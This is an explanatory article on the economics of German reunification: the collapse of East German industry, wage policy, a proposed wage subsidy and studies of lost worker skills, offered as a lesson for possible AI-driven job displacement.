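# What the Reunification of Divided Nations Teaches About Absorbing People After Abrupt Technological Change

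## What happened when the two Germanys united, and why compare it with a technological shock?

German reunification was the accession of the German Democratic Republic (GDR), the communist state in the east of the country, to the Federal Republic of Germany on 3 October 1990. Within a year, some sixteen million people exchanged their currency, laws and political system for those of a much richer neighbour. Their economy collapsed, and employment fell by 35 percent between 1989 and 1992, according to Burda and Hunt's *From Reunification to Economic Integration* (2001). Economists use the term transition shock for the sudden fall in output and jobs when an economy is opened all at once to new prices, technology and rules. South Korea has studied the German case for decades in case it must one day absorb the North. The case is also relevant to a newer worry, that artificial intelligence (AI)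 could strip many people's work of its value within a few years.

### The planned economy of the East

Germany's division began at the end of the Second World War, when the Soviet Union occupied the east and the United States, Britain and France occupied the west. Each side became a separate state in 1949. According to German History Intersections' *Constitution of the German Democratic Republic* (1949), the East German constitution came into force five months after Western politicians adopted theirs, the Basic Law, and the drafters of both had a united Germany in mind.

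Forty years later the two economies had little in common. In the East the state owned almost every larger business and planners allocated materials and labour, so managers had no meaningful prices for judging what was scarce (Enenkel and Rösel 2022, *German Reunification*). Half of all Eastern workers had jobs in industry, against a third in the West. Most Eastern industrial workers were employed by a *Kombinat*, a state conglomerate that bundled many factories under one management. In the GDR, 88 percent of industrial employees worked in firms with at least 500 people, compared with 38 percent in West Germany (Akerlof, Rose and colleagues 1991, *East Germany in from the Cold*).

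Unemployment did not officially exist in East Germany. Article 24 of the constitution, published in *Gesetzblatt Teil I Nr. 47* (1974), gave every citizen the right to a job and to choose it freely, within the needs of society and their own qualifications. The same article, in *Verfassung Deutsche Demokratische Republik* (1974), also made work a duty. Firms therefore had little reason to lay off people they did not need, and workers had little reason to fear losing their jobs.

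On 30 October 1989 Gerhard Schürer, the head of the State Planning Commission, and four other senior officials gave the Politburo, the ruling party's top committee, a secret report on how badly the East German economy was doing. *Analyse der ökonomischen Lage der DDR mit Schlußfolgerungen* (Schürer, Beil and colleagues, 1989) put Eastern labour productivity 40 percent below the West German level. By its measure, industrial equipment was 54 percent worn out, up from 47 percent in 1975, and construction equipment was 67 percent worn out. Four in ten industrial workers still worked by hand. Debt to the non-socialist world, in the foreign-currency marks the planners used, had grown from 2 billion in 1970 to 49 billion. Just to stop it growing in 1990, the country would have had to cut consumption by 25 to 30 percent. The officials thought insolvency was imminent. In January 1990 the party newspaper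 *Neues Deutschland* gave the public a milder version, printing figures that statisticians had until then withheld. It reported that a fifth of all equipment was worn out and that productivity was about 40 percent below the West's (translated in *The Collapse of the GDR Economy*, German History in Documents and Images, 1990).

Even the secret figure was too favourable to the East. Dornbusch and Wolf (1994), in *East German Economic Reconstruction*, estimate that an Eastern worker produced about a third of what a Western one did at the time of the currency change. They put output per worker in 1991 at DM 27,034 in the East and DM 86,341 in the West. Part of the discrepancy came from exaggeration. The Economics Observatory, a British site where economists summarise research, notes that the GDR's statisticians over-reported industrial output. The rest came from how planners valued goods. They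 could record a camera at whatever price the state had set, whereas a buyer with a choice would compare it with a Japanese or West German one. Few Eastern buyers had that choice until 1990.

### From the opening of the Wall to union

The Wall opened on 9 November 1989, after weeks of mass protest. The historian Hertle used the archives of the East German party and state to reconstruct the decisions of those weeks and the accidents that helped open the Wall. East Germans had been leaving since the summer, and Dornbusch and Wolf count about 540,000 who moved west between then and unification.

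That autumn the East German mark fell to seven to the deutsche mark, and at times that winter it fell further. Eastern wages, already low, lost value with it. By the spring demonstrators were chanting a rhyme, recorded in Eurozine's *The price of unity*, that said they would stay if the deutsche mark came to them and would go to it if it did not. The West German government had by then refused to pay to stabilise the GDR as it stood. In February 1990, according to *Monetary, Economic and Social Union*, a page in a web history of the 1989 revolution, it proposed bringing the GDR into the Western monetary and economic system as fast as possible. In March East Germans voted in their first free election since 1932 and elected a conservative government that was allied with the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, and favoured rapid union.

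The two governments signed a first treaty on 18 May. *The State Treaty between the FRG and the GDR* (1990), reproduced in German History in Documents and Images, made the deutsche mark the only currency from 1 July, under the control of the Bundesbank, the West German central bank. It also made private ownership, free prices and free movement of labour and capital the rule. The GDR agreed to adopt Western labour law, including collective bargaining between unions and employers without the state, as well as Western-style unemployment insurance, pensions and social assistance.

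The most contested term of monetary union was the conversion rate. Wages, pensions and rents were converted at one East German mark to one deutsche mark, and larger savings at two to one. The Bundesbank had wanted two to one for wages as well, and representatives of the GDR's own State Bank had called for seven to one. Since 1988 the GDR's foreign trade bank had used a secret internal rate of 4.40 East German marks per deutsche mark, so monetary union raised the price of East German exports about fourfold, according to Eurozine. Dornbusch and Wolf judge the decision more favorably. At one to one, Eastern wages and productivity were both about a third of Western levels, so parity looked broadly reasonable at the time.

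Political union took another three months. Negotiators needed only two of them for the second treaty, according to *German Unity*, another page of the same web history. On 23 August the East German parliament voted to join the Federal Republic, and on 3 October the GDR ceased to exist. Under the *Treaty on the Establishment of German Unity*, available from German History in Documents and Images, the Basic Law, West German federal law and European Community law took effect in the East that day, with few exceptions. Eastern law could deviate from the Basic Law until the end of 1992, and from certain parts of it until the end of 1995, where full adjustment was not yet possible.

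West Germany's Basic Law offered two legal routes to unification. Under Article 146, the Germans could have written a new constitution together, while under Article 23, other parts of Germany could join the existing state. The governments chose Article 23, so the GDR legally dissolved into the Federal Republic. Enenkel and Rösel find that the only overall strategy behind the policies that followed was to copy the West, down to using Western averages as targets for police numbers and school sizes. They add that Westerners filled many of the leading posts. A new public agency, the Treuhandanstalt (Treuhand), took over the state firms to sell or close them.

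Unification happened quickly for several reasons. Politicians most often cited the fear of an exodus from the East. Voters had just shown at the polls that they wanted the deutsche mark, and the GDR's own planners knew its finances could not sustain it for long. With a complete and irreversible change, investors would also know which laws applied. Finally, West German institutions had a good record, since West Germans credited them with their own recovery after 1945.

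The exodus argument was the weakest of these. Dornbusch and Wolf think the forecasts of mass migration were implausible because they projected forward the first rush after the Wall opened; after that wave, they report, barely 1 percent of the population left each year. The new currency didn't keep everyone at home, either. According to Eurozine, 1.4 million people moved from East to West within four years. Czechoslovakia, almost as wealthy as the GDR and with nearly as many people, instead let its currency fall to about a third of its official value to keep exports cheap and factories open. It could do that because there was no richer country whose citizenship its people already held. With a cheap East German mark and an open border, a nurse in Leipzig could have earned several times as much by taking a train to Hanover.

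### What makes the case comparable to a technological shock

On 1 July 1990, East Germans who had worked behind a closed border were suddenly exposed to a far more productive economy, with no tariff or exchange rate between the two. The cars, machine tools and bookkeeping methods that drove Eastern firms out of business had been in ordinary use in the West for years. But for a worker in an Eastern camera factory, the effect was much the same as if someone had that morning switched on a machine that made better cameras with a third of the labour. The factory still stood and the worker was as skilled as the day before, but customers could now buy elsewhere.

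By September 1990 West German goods already made up 90 percent of retail sales of fruit yogurt in the East and 96 percent of chocolate, according to newspaper figures that Dornbusch and Wolf reproduce. Akerlof and colleagues concluded that most Eastern firms were worth less than nothing as going concerns because they would cost more to run than they earned, though a buyer might still want the land or the scrap.

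Experience lost value in the same way. It is part of what economists call human capital, the schooling, experience and know-how that raise what a person can earn. Eastern managers are the clearest example. Under central planning, a good manager was above all someone who could get hold of supplies. Once any firm with money could order what it needed, that skill was worth almost nothing. The managers had forgotten none of what they knew about running an organisation, but Dornbusch and Wolf write of its "near complete depreciation".

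The real product wage, which is the wage divided by the price of what the worker makes, shows what happened to labour costs. A toolmaker who earned 1,200 marks a month and made tools that sold for 3,000 would have taken 40 percent of sales in wages. If he earned DM 1,200 after monetary union and the same tools sold for only DM 1,500, his wage would take 80 percent, before the firm had paid for steel or electricity. The real figures were close to this. In the data of Akerlof and colleagues, the average industrial wage rose from 1,205 marks in the second quarter of 1990 to DM 1,335 in July, while the index of industrial producer prices fell from 98.4 in May to 51.7 in July. The real product wage therefore about doubled in a few weeks, though workers were hardly better off because consumer prices had barely moved.

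People in the East could keep spending because public money came from the West. Net transfers are the public money sent to a region minus the taxes and contributions raised there. If the pension fund pays DM 1,000 to retired people in Dresden and collects DM 600 from workers there, the net transfer is DM 400. By Dornbusch and Wolf's figures, the East consumed and invested about DM 340 billion worth of goods and services in 1991 but produced DM 196 billion, and transfers from the West covered most of the difference.

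The comparison with a technological shock has limits. Burda, in *What kind of shock was it?*, treats unification as the integration of two regions, in which investment flowed into the East and people moved out of it. Eastern workers could move to jobs that used the better technology, with the same language and full rights, and the owners of that technology could also bring it to them. A new machine gives workers access to better technology only if somebody hires them to work with it. Eastern wages were also partly a matter of choice, because governments fixed the conversion rate and unions then bargained pay upwards. East Germans therefore went through a productivity shock and a pay rise at the same time, and only the productivity shock resembles the arrival of a new technology. Finally, West Germany, with four times the East's population, was ready to pay. AI might well reduce the value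 of people's skills as unification did, but without any of these other conditions.

### Other unifications, and why Germany supplies most of the evidence

Two other divided countries have united in modern times, but neither provides much data for comparison. Vietnam united by conquest when North Vietnamese forces took Saigon in April 1975, and the new state was formally established in July 1976. The planned economy absorbed the market economy, the reverse of the German case. The victors sent people to re-education camps, and hundreds of thousands fled by sea. In 1986 the government began to dismantle the planned system. Yemen united by agreement in May 1990, a few months before Germany, when the leaders of the north and the Marxist south merged two poor states and shared the government posts. They never fully merged their armies, and in 1994 the two sides fought a civil war, which the north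 won. Yemen shows how a union can fail politically, but neither half was much more productive than the other, so there was no shock like Germany's.

Germany is different partly because its reunification is, according to the Economics Observatory, unusually well documented. The Observatory cites long-running data on individuals, which let researchers follow the same person from a job in a *Kombinat* to whatever came next. It also cites natural comparisons with Poland, Czechoslovakia and other countries that left communism at the same time without a rich partner.

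Two things make this evidence harder to interpret. The GDR's own statistics are a poor baseline, so any figure for output before unification is partly a guess. The East was also more industrial than the West and voted further to the left before the division, and some of what looks like a legacy of the GDR, or damage from 1990, is older than both.

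## Why did a third of East German jobs disappear within three years?

Eastern jobs disappeared because most firms could no longer sell their goods for what it cost to make them. Selling prices halved, wages rose, and customers switched to Western goods, first in eastern Germany and a few months later in the Soviet bloc. Economists who studied the collapse largely agree on this sequence, but disagree about how many jobs a different wage policy would have saved and whether anyone could have held Eastern wages down with the West next door.

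### Prices halved and wages did not

Monetary union put Eastern firms in what Akerlof and colleagues call a price-cost squeeze. Producer prices fell by half on average and by more than two thirds in chemicals and textiles. Wages were converted one for one and kept rising after July, and by October the real product wage was almost three times its January level.

Suppose that early in 1990 an East German factory sells bicycles for 400 marks each. It spends 150 marks on materials and 100 on wages, and the other 150 go on state levies, interest and depreciation. In July a similar Western bicycle costs DM 200, so the factory has to charge the same. The old levies are gone, and cheaper imports bring materials down to DM 100. If wages stayed at DM 100 a bicycle, the factory would just break even. But average industrial pay rose by 42 percent between the first quarter of 1990 and October. That brings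 wages to DM 142 and total spending to DM 242 a bicycle, so the factory would lose less money by closing. If the treaty had converted wages at two to one and the same pay rises had followed, wages would have come to DM 71 and the factory would have made DM 29 on each bicycle.

### How many firms could cover their costs

To find out how many real firms were in this position, Akerlof and colleagues used unpublished records from the East German planning ministry. The records listed how many East German marks each of 116 *Kombinate*, which made up almost the whole industrial sector, spent to earn one deutsche mark in Western markets. These export earnings were a fair measure of what the goods were worth because Western customers, unlike East German ones, had a choice.

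In 1989 East German firms spent an average of 3.73 East German marks to earn one Deutsche Mark from exports. Outside the energy sector, only the Meissen porcelain works spent less than one. Pentacon of Dresden, which made Praktica cameras, spent 7.04, and it went into liquidation within months of monetary union.

The economists then adjusted these figures to the conditions of October 1990 to estimate each firm's short-run variable cost, which is what it must pay for wages, materials and essential repairs to keep producing, without any return on its capital. Removing the GDR's taxes, profits and interest charges, and adding the new social insurance contributions, cut costs by 36 percent. Halving depreciation cut them by another 5 percentage points and cheaper imported inputs by another 20, while higher wages added back about 10. Costs were therefore about 51 percent lower, which matches the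 actual fall in producer prices and suggests that the method was sound.

After the adjustment, the average *Kombinat* still spent DM 1.84 to earn DM 1. Only 14 of the 116 spent less than they earned, and they employed 8 percent of the industrial workers in the sample. These figures cover only industry, so they do not mean that 92 percent of all East German jobs were unviable, since shops, schools and hospitals did not have to compete with West German factories.

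The estimate is rough. Akerlof and colleagues applied the same cost adjustment to every *Kombinat* in a sector, and a conglomerate's average could hide a low-cost plant. The Zeiss conglomerate, for example, included both Pentacon and a precision instrument maker in Jena whose costs were a third of Pentacon's. The calculation also left out any improvement in how firms worked. A 10 percent rise in productivity would have lifted the share of workers in viable firms from 8 to 12 percent. But the calculation was generous in assuming that firms could sell everything they made.

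*Factor Price Distortions and Public Subsidies in East Germany* (Sinn, 1995) reports that four out of five East German manufacturing jobs had disappeared by 1994 and that subsidies were sustaining a considerable share of the rest.

### Customers at home and in the Soviet bloc

Even a firm with low costs needed buyers, and after monetary union East Germans switched to Western goods. Households still saved 13.5 percent of their net income in September 1990, slightly more than the year before, but West German firms shipped goods to the East that month worth nearly four times as much as in September 1989. Good Eastern products disappeared from the shelves along with the bad ones. Akerlof and colleagues acknowledge that Western retail chains may have been partly responsible, because they opened branches quickly and may not have ordered from Eastern suppliers.

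Falling sales also raised the cost of each item. If orders at the bicycle factory halve and it keeps all its workers, wages per bicycle double from DM 142 to DM 284. Something close to this happened across Eastern industry, where output per worker fell by about 40 percent between May and August 1990. Production dropped much faster than employment, partly because the state paid for short-time work, in which people keep their jobs on reduced hours. By February 1991, 21.5 percent of the workforce was on short time and another 8.9 percent were unemployed.

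Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union kept buying East German goods for another six months. Germany had promised the Soviet Union that East German firms would honour their contracts, and the government covered the losses. A Wartburg car, for example, cost DM 14,400 to build and sold abroad for DM 7,600. Then, on 1 January 1991, trade within Comecon, the Soviet bloc's trading organisation, switched to hard currency. Its members could now spend their money on Western goods, as East Germans had done. Moscow authorised orders worth only DM 9 billion for 1991, and even that took a special negotiation with the German economics minister.

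The loss of export markets in the socialist countries made the collapse deeper and longer but cannot have started it, although German politicians and unions often blamed it. East German industrial output fell by 35 percent in July 1990 alone, while exports to those countries rose slightly in the third quarter. In December, output was less than half its 1989 level.

### Who bargained the wages

Wages kept rising while jobs vanished, even though mass unemployment usually holds pay down. In *Germany's Economic Unification*, Sinn attributes this to who negotiated the contracts. The decisive talks took place in early 1991, when the Treuhand had sold few firms and there were hardly any private owners to resist pay claims. West German employers' associations therefore negotiated for Eastern employers, and West German unions advised the new Eastern ones. In March the metalworkers' union, IG Metall,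 signed a contract that set the pattern for others and promised wage parity with the West in 1994.

Sinn thinks the negotiators' main aim was to protect Western firms and jobs from a cheap competitor. He infers this from their interests, but there is some direct evidence on the union side. In January 1991 the German unions' journal warned that an Eastern "reserve army" would drive down Western wages. A spokesman for the chemical workers' union said it wanted Western pay levels as soon as possible and would accept losing up to 40 percent of the jobs.

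Akerlof and colleagues add reasons for the pay rises that don't assume bad faith. Eastern managers expected to lose their jobs whatever pay deal they signed. The Treuhand owned the firms but stayed out of the pay talks, because German governments traditionally leave wages to unions and employers. Unemployment benefit depended on a worker's last wage, so anyone who expected to be dismissed gained from a pay rise beforehand. Union leaders said that higher pay would stop people from moving west, although a survey by the same economists found that a lack of jobs was more likely to make them leave.

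Before monetary union, an hour of East German manufacturing labour cost about 7 percent as much as in West Germany, at the exchange rate the GDR used for trade. The figure rose to 37 percent soon after union and about 72 percent by 1995, then levelled off. Eastern labour costs therefore rose about tenfold in five years relative to West Germany's. Currency conversion, with some early pay deals, raised them fivefold, and later bargaining doubled them.

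That seems to make the conversion rate the main cause, but Dornbusch and Wolf (1992), in *Economic Transition in Eastern Germany*, blame "unions and geography". They argue that unions were aiming for parity whatever the starting point, so a lower rate would have led to bigger pay rises and the same final wage. Akerlof and colleagues reply that negotiators often bargain over the size of an increase, so a lower starting wage would have kept later wages lower too. Their evidence is thin. Among the workers they asked who had received a rise, 69 percent believed that they would be earning much less if wages had been converted at two to one.

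Even the two-to-one rate would not have saved most of Eastern industry. Akerlof and colleagues calculate that halving labour costs more than quadruples the share of industrial workers in viable firms, from 8 to 37 percent, but still leaves almost two thirds in firms that lose money on what they make. Sinn gets a similar ratio from the rule of thumb that wages 1 percent lower mean about 2 percent more employment. He concludes that industry would have kept four times as many jobs if the 1991 talks had not doubled wages, though the rule comes from much smaller wage changes.

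Both calculations assume that Eastern wages could have stayed low. Wolf doubted it. Most East Germans lived close enough to the old border or to West Berlin to commute, and an Eastern factory that paid half the Western wage would have had to compete for workers with employers an hour away.

### What the collapse amounted to

Normally when a country opens up to trade, some industries shrink while others grow and hire. In the East, every industrial sector shrank. By January 1991, vacancies had fallen to 15 percent of their level a year earlier, so people who lost their jobs had few others to apply for.

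Burda and Hunt estimate that gross domestic product (GDP) fell by about 30 percent between 1989 and 1992. Value added in industry fell by more than 60 percent, far more than the 35 percent drop in employment. Dornbusch and Wolf estimate a 42 percent fall in GDP, and Sinn one of more than 40 percent, but both measure to 1991, the worst year. Burda and Hunt's annual growth rates imply a 35 percent drop by then, followed by 7 percent growth in 1992. The remaining gap probably arises because the value of East German output in 1989 is uncertain. By any of these estimates, the fall to 1991 was at least as deep as the US decline in the Great Depression, which Sinn puts at about a third.

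The unemployment rate understates the job losses. It passed 15 percent in 1992, but Burda and Hunt put it at 33 percent when they include people in early retirement, involuntary part-time work, make-work jobs and training schemes. Others had left the region or were commuting to the West, and many women had stopped looking for work.

Some of the job losses were unavoidable because the East had a far larger share of its workers in factories than the West did. Sinn estimates that moving to the Western pattern could explain a fall in employment of at most 25 percent, compared with an actual fall of 42 percent by 1994. By that estimate, more than half the losses might have happened under any wage policy.

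### Czechoslovakia's cheaper currency

Czechoslovakia's labour stayed cheap because the country devalued its currency. The changes below are the sums of the yearly growth rates that Burda and Hunt list for several of Germany's neighbours over the three years to 1992.

| 1989 to 1992 | Change in GDP | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| East Germany | −30% | −35% |
| Czech Republic | −15% | −9% |
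| Slovakia | −22% | −13% |
| Hungary | −18% | −21% |
| Poland | −16% | −11% |

All of these countries lost their Soviet-bloc markets and had state firms with old machines, but the share of jobs lost in the Czech lands was a quarter of that in East Germany. The obvious difference is labour costs. By Dornbusch and Wolf's figures, East German wages were already ten times those in Czechoslovakia. Jobless Czechs also found work faster. Sinn calculates that in 1992, 2.2 percent of Czechs who had lost their jobs found new ones each month, against 0.6 percent of East Germans.

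A cheap currency let weak Czech firms carry on as before, and their unpaid loans piled up in the banks until a crisis broke out in 1996 and 1997. Czech GDP then fell by 2.3 percent in 1998. East German firms had no such protection, and output per worker rose from 44 percent of the Western level in 1991 to 71 percent in 1995. Sinn points out that some of that gain came from closing the least productive plants, which raises average productivity even if nobody in the surviving plants works any better. The East was not thriving by the end of the decade either, with growth of about 1 percent a year and registered unemployment near 19 percent.

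### The proposal to subsidise jobs

The East had given up its own currency and could not devalue. A wage subsidy can do some of the same work, because it makes labour cheaper for the employer without cutting what the worker takes home. In 1991 Akerlof and colleagues proposed what they called self-eliminating flexible employment bonuses. The state would pay private employers in the East a bonus for every worker, and the bonus would shrink as Eastern pay caught up with Western pay:

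bonus = *s* × *w₀* × (*w\** − *w*) / (*w\** − *w₀*)

Here *w₀* is the Eastern cost of a worker at the start, *w* the Eastern cost now, *w\** the Western cost and *s* the share of the starting cost that the state covers. Suppose a worker costs DM 1,500 a month in the East and DM 3,000 in the West, and *s* is 75 percent. The bonus starts at DM 1,125, falls to DM 562.50 when the Eastern worker costs DM 2,250, and reaches zero at DM 3,000. The formula was also meant to restrain the unions. A raise of DM 100 would cost the employer DM 175, since the firm would also lose DM 75 of its bonus, so high pay claims would lead to more job losses.

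The economists argued that the scheme would be cheap because the state was already paying for people without work. A parent who earns DM 1,000 before tax costs the employer DM 1,182.50, including DM 182.50 in social insurance. When an unemployed parent takes such a job, the state saves DM 525 in benefit and collects DM 365 in social insurance and DM 45 in income tax. The total, DM 935, is 79.1 percent of the cost of the job. Benefits drop after a year, and the share the state recovers then falls to 72.6 percent.

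A general subsidy also goes to employers of people who would have had jobs anyway, and the state recovers nothing for them. If 100 subsidised workers each cost DM 100, a 75 percent subsidy costs the state DM 7,500. The state recovers DM 79.10 for each worker who would otherwise be jobless, so it breaks even only if about 95 of the 100 would be. If they would otherwise be in their second year of unemployment, it recovers only DM 72.60 each, or at most DM 7,260, and cannot break even. A 50 percent subsidy is much safer because, at DM 79.10 each, it breaks even with about 63 workers who would otherwise be jobless.

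Akerlof and colleagues estimated that a subsidy of 75 percent of labour costs would raise the share of industrial workers employed by viable firms from 8 to 77 percent. About 89 in every 100 subsidised workers would then owe their jobs to the subsidy, short of the 95 needed for it to break even. With a 50 percent subsidy the figure would be 78, well above the 63 needed. Yet they expected the 75 percent subsidy to save DM 22.3 billion a year and the 50 percent subsidy DM 11.9 billion. The larger saving depends on the sale of the Treuhand's firms, which the subsidy would make more valuable, and they assumed that bidders would pay the state for that added value. Without this assumption, the 75 percent subsidy would lose a little money. They also assumed that viable firms would fill every job and that the subsidy would not push wages up.

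Dornbusch and Wolf opposed lasting subsidies for people in work because they thought these would demoralise workers and slow modernisation. They preferred unemployment pay, training premiums and finance for small businesses. The proposed bonus to employers was meant to shrink as Eastern pay caught up with Western pay, but it would have shrunk slowly. Eastern pay rose from about half the Western level in early 1991 and later stuck at 72 percent, so employers would still have been receiving more than half of the original bonus at the end of the decade.

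Sinn thought wage subsidies were the best policy in principle, but in 1995 he judged that it was probably too late for them and that there was no money to fund them. He suggested that firms cut wages and give their existing workers shares worth as much as the pay they gave up. New recruits would get the lower wage without the shares, so firms could afford to hire more of them. Meanwhile the government was subsidising capital instead of labour, so generously that Sinn calculated a typical industrial project could lose 5.1 percent of its capital every year before tax and still compete with a normal investment.

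The bonus plan made little progress in Germany. The unions had proposed a similar idea in 1990 but withdrew it when they realised that profitable firms would receive the money too. In a comment published with Dornbusch and Wolf's paper, the economist Lewis Alexander thought the obstacle was political, because the government had promised East Germans higher incomes and could hardly run a scheme designed to hold their wages down.

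## Whose skills lost their value?

After 1990, employers in eastern Germany still paid more for schooling but paid little or nothing extra for experience gained under the old system. Older workers had more of that experience, so they lost the most. Studies of eastern pay broadly agree on this but not on the reason. One explanation is skill obsolescence, in which skills a worker still has lose their market value. The other is that the planned economy had put many people in the wrong jobs, and that their pay could recover once they changed jobs.

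### What experience is worth in an earnings equation

Economists usually measure the value of schooling and experience with an equation that goes back to Jacob Mincer's work in the 1970s:

ln(*w*) = *a* + *b* × *S* + *c* × *E* − *d* × *E*²

In this equation, *w* is a worker's wage, *S* the years of schooling and training, and *E* the years of work. Because the equation uses the natural logarithm of the wage, ln, *b* and *c* can be read roughly as percentages. Researchers survey workers and find the values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that best fit their pay. *The Changing Value Of Human Capital in Eastern Europe* (Bird, Schwarze and Wagner, 1992) estimates *b* at 0.067, *c* at 0.033 and *d* at 0.0005 for West German working men in 1990. Its equation also includes years with the current employer, which add little, and traits such as marital status. Another year of schooling raised pay by about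 7 percent, and the first year of work raised it by about 3 percent. Because of the squared term, each further year of work adds a little less to pay, until after 33 years another one adds nothing.

Suppose two East German men, aged 25 and 50, each had twelve years of schooling and training and started work at 18. Suppose also that a Western firm pays beginners with the same schooling DM 2,000 a month.

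| | Man of 25 | Man of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of work | 7 | 32 |
| Value of experience in the equation | 0.033 × 7 − 0.0005 × 49 = 0.207 | 0.033 × 32 − 0.0005 × 1,024 = 0.544 |
| Pay of a Westerner with the same record | DM 2,459 | DM 3,446 |
| Pay if Eastern experience counts for nothing | DM 2,000 | DM 2,000 |
| Shortfall | 19% | 42% |

The 42 percent is the gap between the older man's pay and a Westerner's, and East German employers had never paid him most of that difference. Experience raised pay only slightly in the GDR. By Bird and colleagues' estimates for Eastern men in 1989, a beginner on 2,000 marks could expect only about 2,150 at 25 and 2,390 at 50. If employers stopped paying extra for experience, the younger man would lose 7 percent of his wage and the older man 16 percent.

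When Bird and colleagues applied the Western values to their sample of Eastern men, they estimated that those under 30 would earn 78 percent as much as similarly schooled Westerners. The figure was 63 percent for men in their thirties and 59 percent for men over 50. A man of 35 would thus lose almost as much as a man of 55, because most of the value of experience builds up in about the first fifteen years. But the younger man would have thirty years to rebuild it.

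### What employers paid for after 1990

All of this assumes that employers ignored Eastern experience. Bird and colleagues tested this by comparing what Eastern men said they had earned in 1989 with what they earned in early 1991. Their data came from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a yearly survey that began in West Germany in 1984 and added Eastern households in June 1990.

Over those two years the return on a year of schooling barely changed, from 4.4 to 4.1 percent. The return on work experience didn't change, which fits the theory poorly. The theory fits better for some kinds of employer. Firms founded after monetary union paid 8.8 percent more for each year of schooling and nothing for earlier work. Firms that the Treuhand had sold paid 7.5 percent more for each year of schooling and very little for experience. The new firms also paid higher wages, and their workers were on average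 four years younger than those in firms the Treuhand still owned. But these groups are small, with 55 men in the new firms and 134 in the privatised ones. The published version, *Wage Effects of the Move toward Free Markets in East Germany* (Bird, Schwarze and Wagner, 1994), also reports significant returns to socialist schooling and none to work experience.

After reunification, Eastern workers' pay depended more on whether their job matched their education. In 1989 an Eastern graduate in a job that did not need a degree earned about 7 percent less than one in a suitable job. By early 1991 the gap was about 20 percent, and the share of men in jobs below their qualifications had risen from 21 to 26 percent. In the 1992 calculation, after allowing for such mismatches, a year of schooling raised pay by 4.5 percent both before and after reunification.

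*A Comparative Analysis of East and West German Labor Markets* (Krueger and Pischke, 1992) used a much larger baseline, a 1988 survey by the GDR's statistical office that covered 28,000 households and took much of its pay data directly from employers. The paper included women and found a return of 7.7 percent per year of schooling in both Germanies. Its figure for the East is higher than that of Bird and colleagues, probably in part because of how it counted years of schooling. An Eastern degree usually took four years and a Western one almost seven, so an equal premium for a degree means a higher return per year in the East.

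By 1991 the wage gain from each year of schooling in the East had fallen to 6.2 percent, a loss of about a fifth. Experience had raised Eastern wages only half as much as Western ones before, and now it raised them slightly less. Krueger and Pischke also studied 117 East Germans who had moved west or commuted there. They earned 6.5 percent more for each year of schooling, close to the Western rate, but their pay hardly rose with experience. Western employers had well-organised workplaces and could have used their skills, so this is some of the better evidence that skills learned on the job in the East had become obsolete. But the group was small, its members had chosen to work in the West, and they were about eight years younger on average than those who worked in the East.

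*The Skill Loss of Older East Germans after Unification* (Gathmann 2005) uses Socio-Economic Panel data up to 2001 to separate work done before unification from work done after it. For men, a year of work in the GDR had no measurable effect on later pay, and for women the effect was small or zero. Work done since 1990 raised pay substantially, by about six times as much per year in the first four years as later on. Experience itself probably explains only part of this gain, because the people with the most new experience had avoided unemployment and may have been better workers anyway. When Gathmann compared each person only with themselves over time, the gain fell by around 30 percent but remained substantial.

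Gathmann then estimated what people would have earned in 1990 if employers had still rewarded experience as they did in 1989. Men with 35 or more years of work would have earned almost 30 percent more than they did, and women 23 percent more. These estimates apply to people with very long careers, though they are often quoted as the loss of workers over 45. They may also be somewhat high, because Krueger and Pischke found that pay rises more steeply with experience in the panel's 1989 figures than in the GDR's own 1988 survey. They traced the difference to a few odd cases among people with little experience. By a simpler measure, the median wage of workers aged 45 and over fell by 10 percent relative to that of 25- to 34-year-olds between 1989 and 1991.

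Hardly anyone who stayed employed lost pay. Hunt found in *Postunification Wage Growth in East Germany* that the median real wage of prime-age Eastern workers rose by 83 percent in the six years after monetary union. Older workers' wages also rose, but from a lower starting point relative to Western wages. In Gathmann's data, those aged 35 to 54 in 1990 earned about a quarter of what Westerners of the same age did, while those under 25 earned about 40 percent.

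Employers also seem to have valued an older person's diploma less. Gathmann found that differences in qualifications, occupations and industries explained little of the pay gap between older and younger men. The rest came from different rewards for the same characteristics. Older men earned less for the same education, perhaps because employers expected them to adapt slowly. A referee suggested that another reason could be that former employees of the Stasi, the secret police, could not enter certain public jobs and may have been more common among older people.

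Another possibility is that experience was never worth much and the GDR overpaid for it. Gathmann rejects this because experience earned less in the GDR than in West Germany. But planners, not customers, decided what long-serving workers earned, so even a small premium could have been too large.

### Wrong skills or wrong jobs?

Spitz-Oener (2007), in *Human Capital, Job Tasks and Technology in East Germany After Reunification*, found that employees in East and West Germany did strikingly similar tasks in 1991, which suggests that Eastern know-how had not become useless. The tasks also changed in much the same way up to 1999, and both patterns held across age groups. The largest gap was in computer use, which the East had nearly closed by the end of the decade. But firms had already shed many workers by 1991, so the comparison covers only those whose jobs had survived.

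In *Explaining the low labor productivity in East Germany*, Fuchs-Schündeln and Izem (2012) used commuting to study whether the problem was workers' skills or their jobs. If Eastern skills were fine but Eastern jobs were poor, people living just east of the old border could take Western jobs, and unemployment would change gradually across the border. If the skills were the problem, Western firms would not hire them, and unemployment would jump at the border. Using a model of commuting and local unemployment, they concluded that most Eastern human capital was usable in the new economy.

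*Spatial Wage Gaps and Frictional Labor Markets* (Heise and Porzio, 2019) found that 25 years after reunification, real wages were still 26 percent lower in the East than in the West, and that 60 percent of the gap came from Western employers paying more for the same quality of labour. By then, though, many people who had built careers in the GDR had retired, so the gap is a weak guide to what their skills were worth in 1990.

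*Transforming Institutions* (Findeisen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for misallocation, meaning people in the wrong jobs. It uses social security records, which list each private-sector employee's workplace, occupation and pay, for about 2.5 million Eastern and 12.7 million Western men aged 25 to 54 between 1992 and 2014. It starts from the premise that the GDR gave people little chance to find work that suited them. The state steered school-leavers into apprenticeships, and in one official survey as many as a third of apprentices entered occupations they had not wanted. Rationed housing made it hard to move, and wages differed too little to make a move worthwhile. Workers changed employer about a third as often as in West Germany.

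In a market economy, people tend to try several jobs while they are young and then settle. An East German of 50 had missed that stage, so Findeisen and colleagues expected older Easterners to make up for it after 1990. In the first years of their data, workers in the East were more than twice as likely as those in the West to change firms in a given year. The gap was wider among older workers, and by 1999 it had almost disappeared. Most of these moves also involved a new occupation, and older men changed occupation more often even when they stayed with the same employer. Men who started work after unification moved about as often in the East as in the West.

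These comparisons are with Westerners of the same age. In absolute terms, young Easterners still changed jobs more often than older ones. Gathmann (2004), in *Understanding Changes in Relative Wages during East Germany's Transition*, found that 21 percent of Eastern men aged 25 to 34 changed jobs each year, compared with 13.5 percent of those 55 and older.

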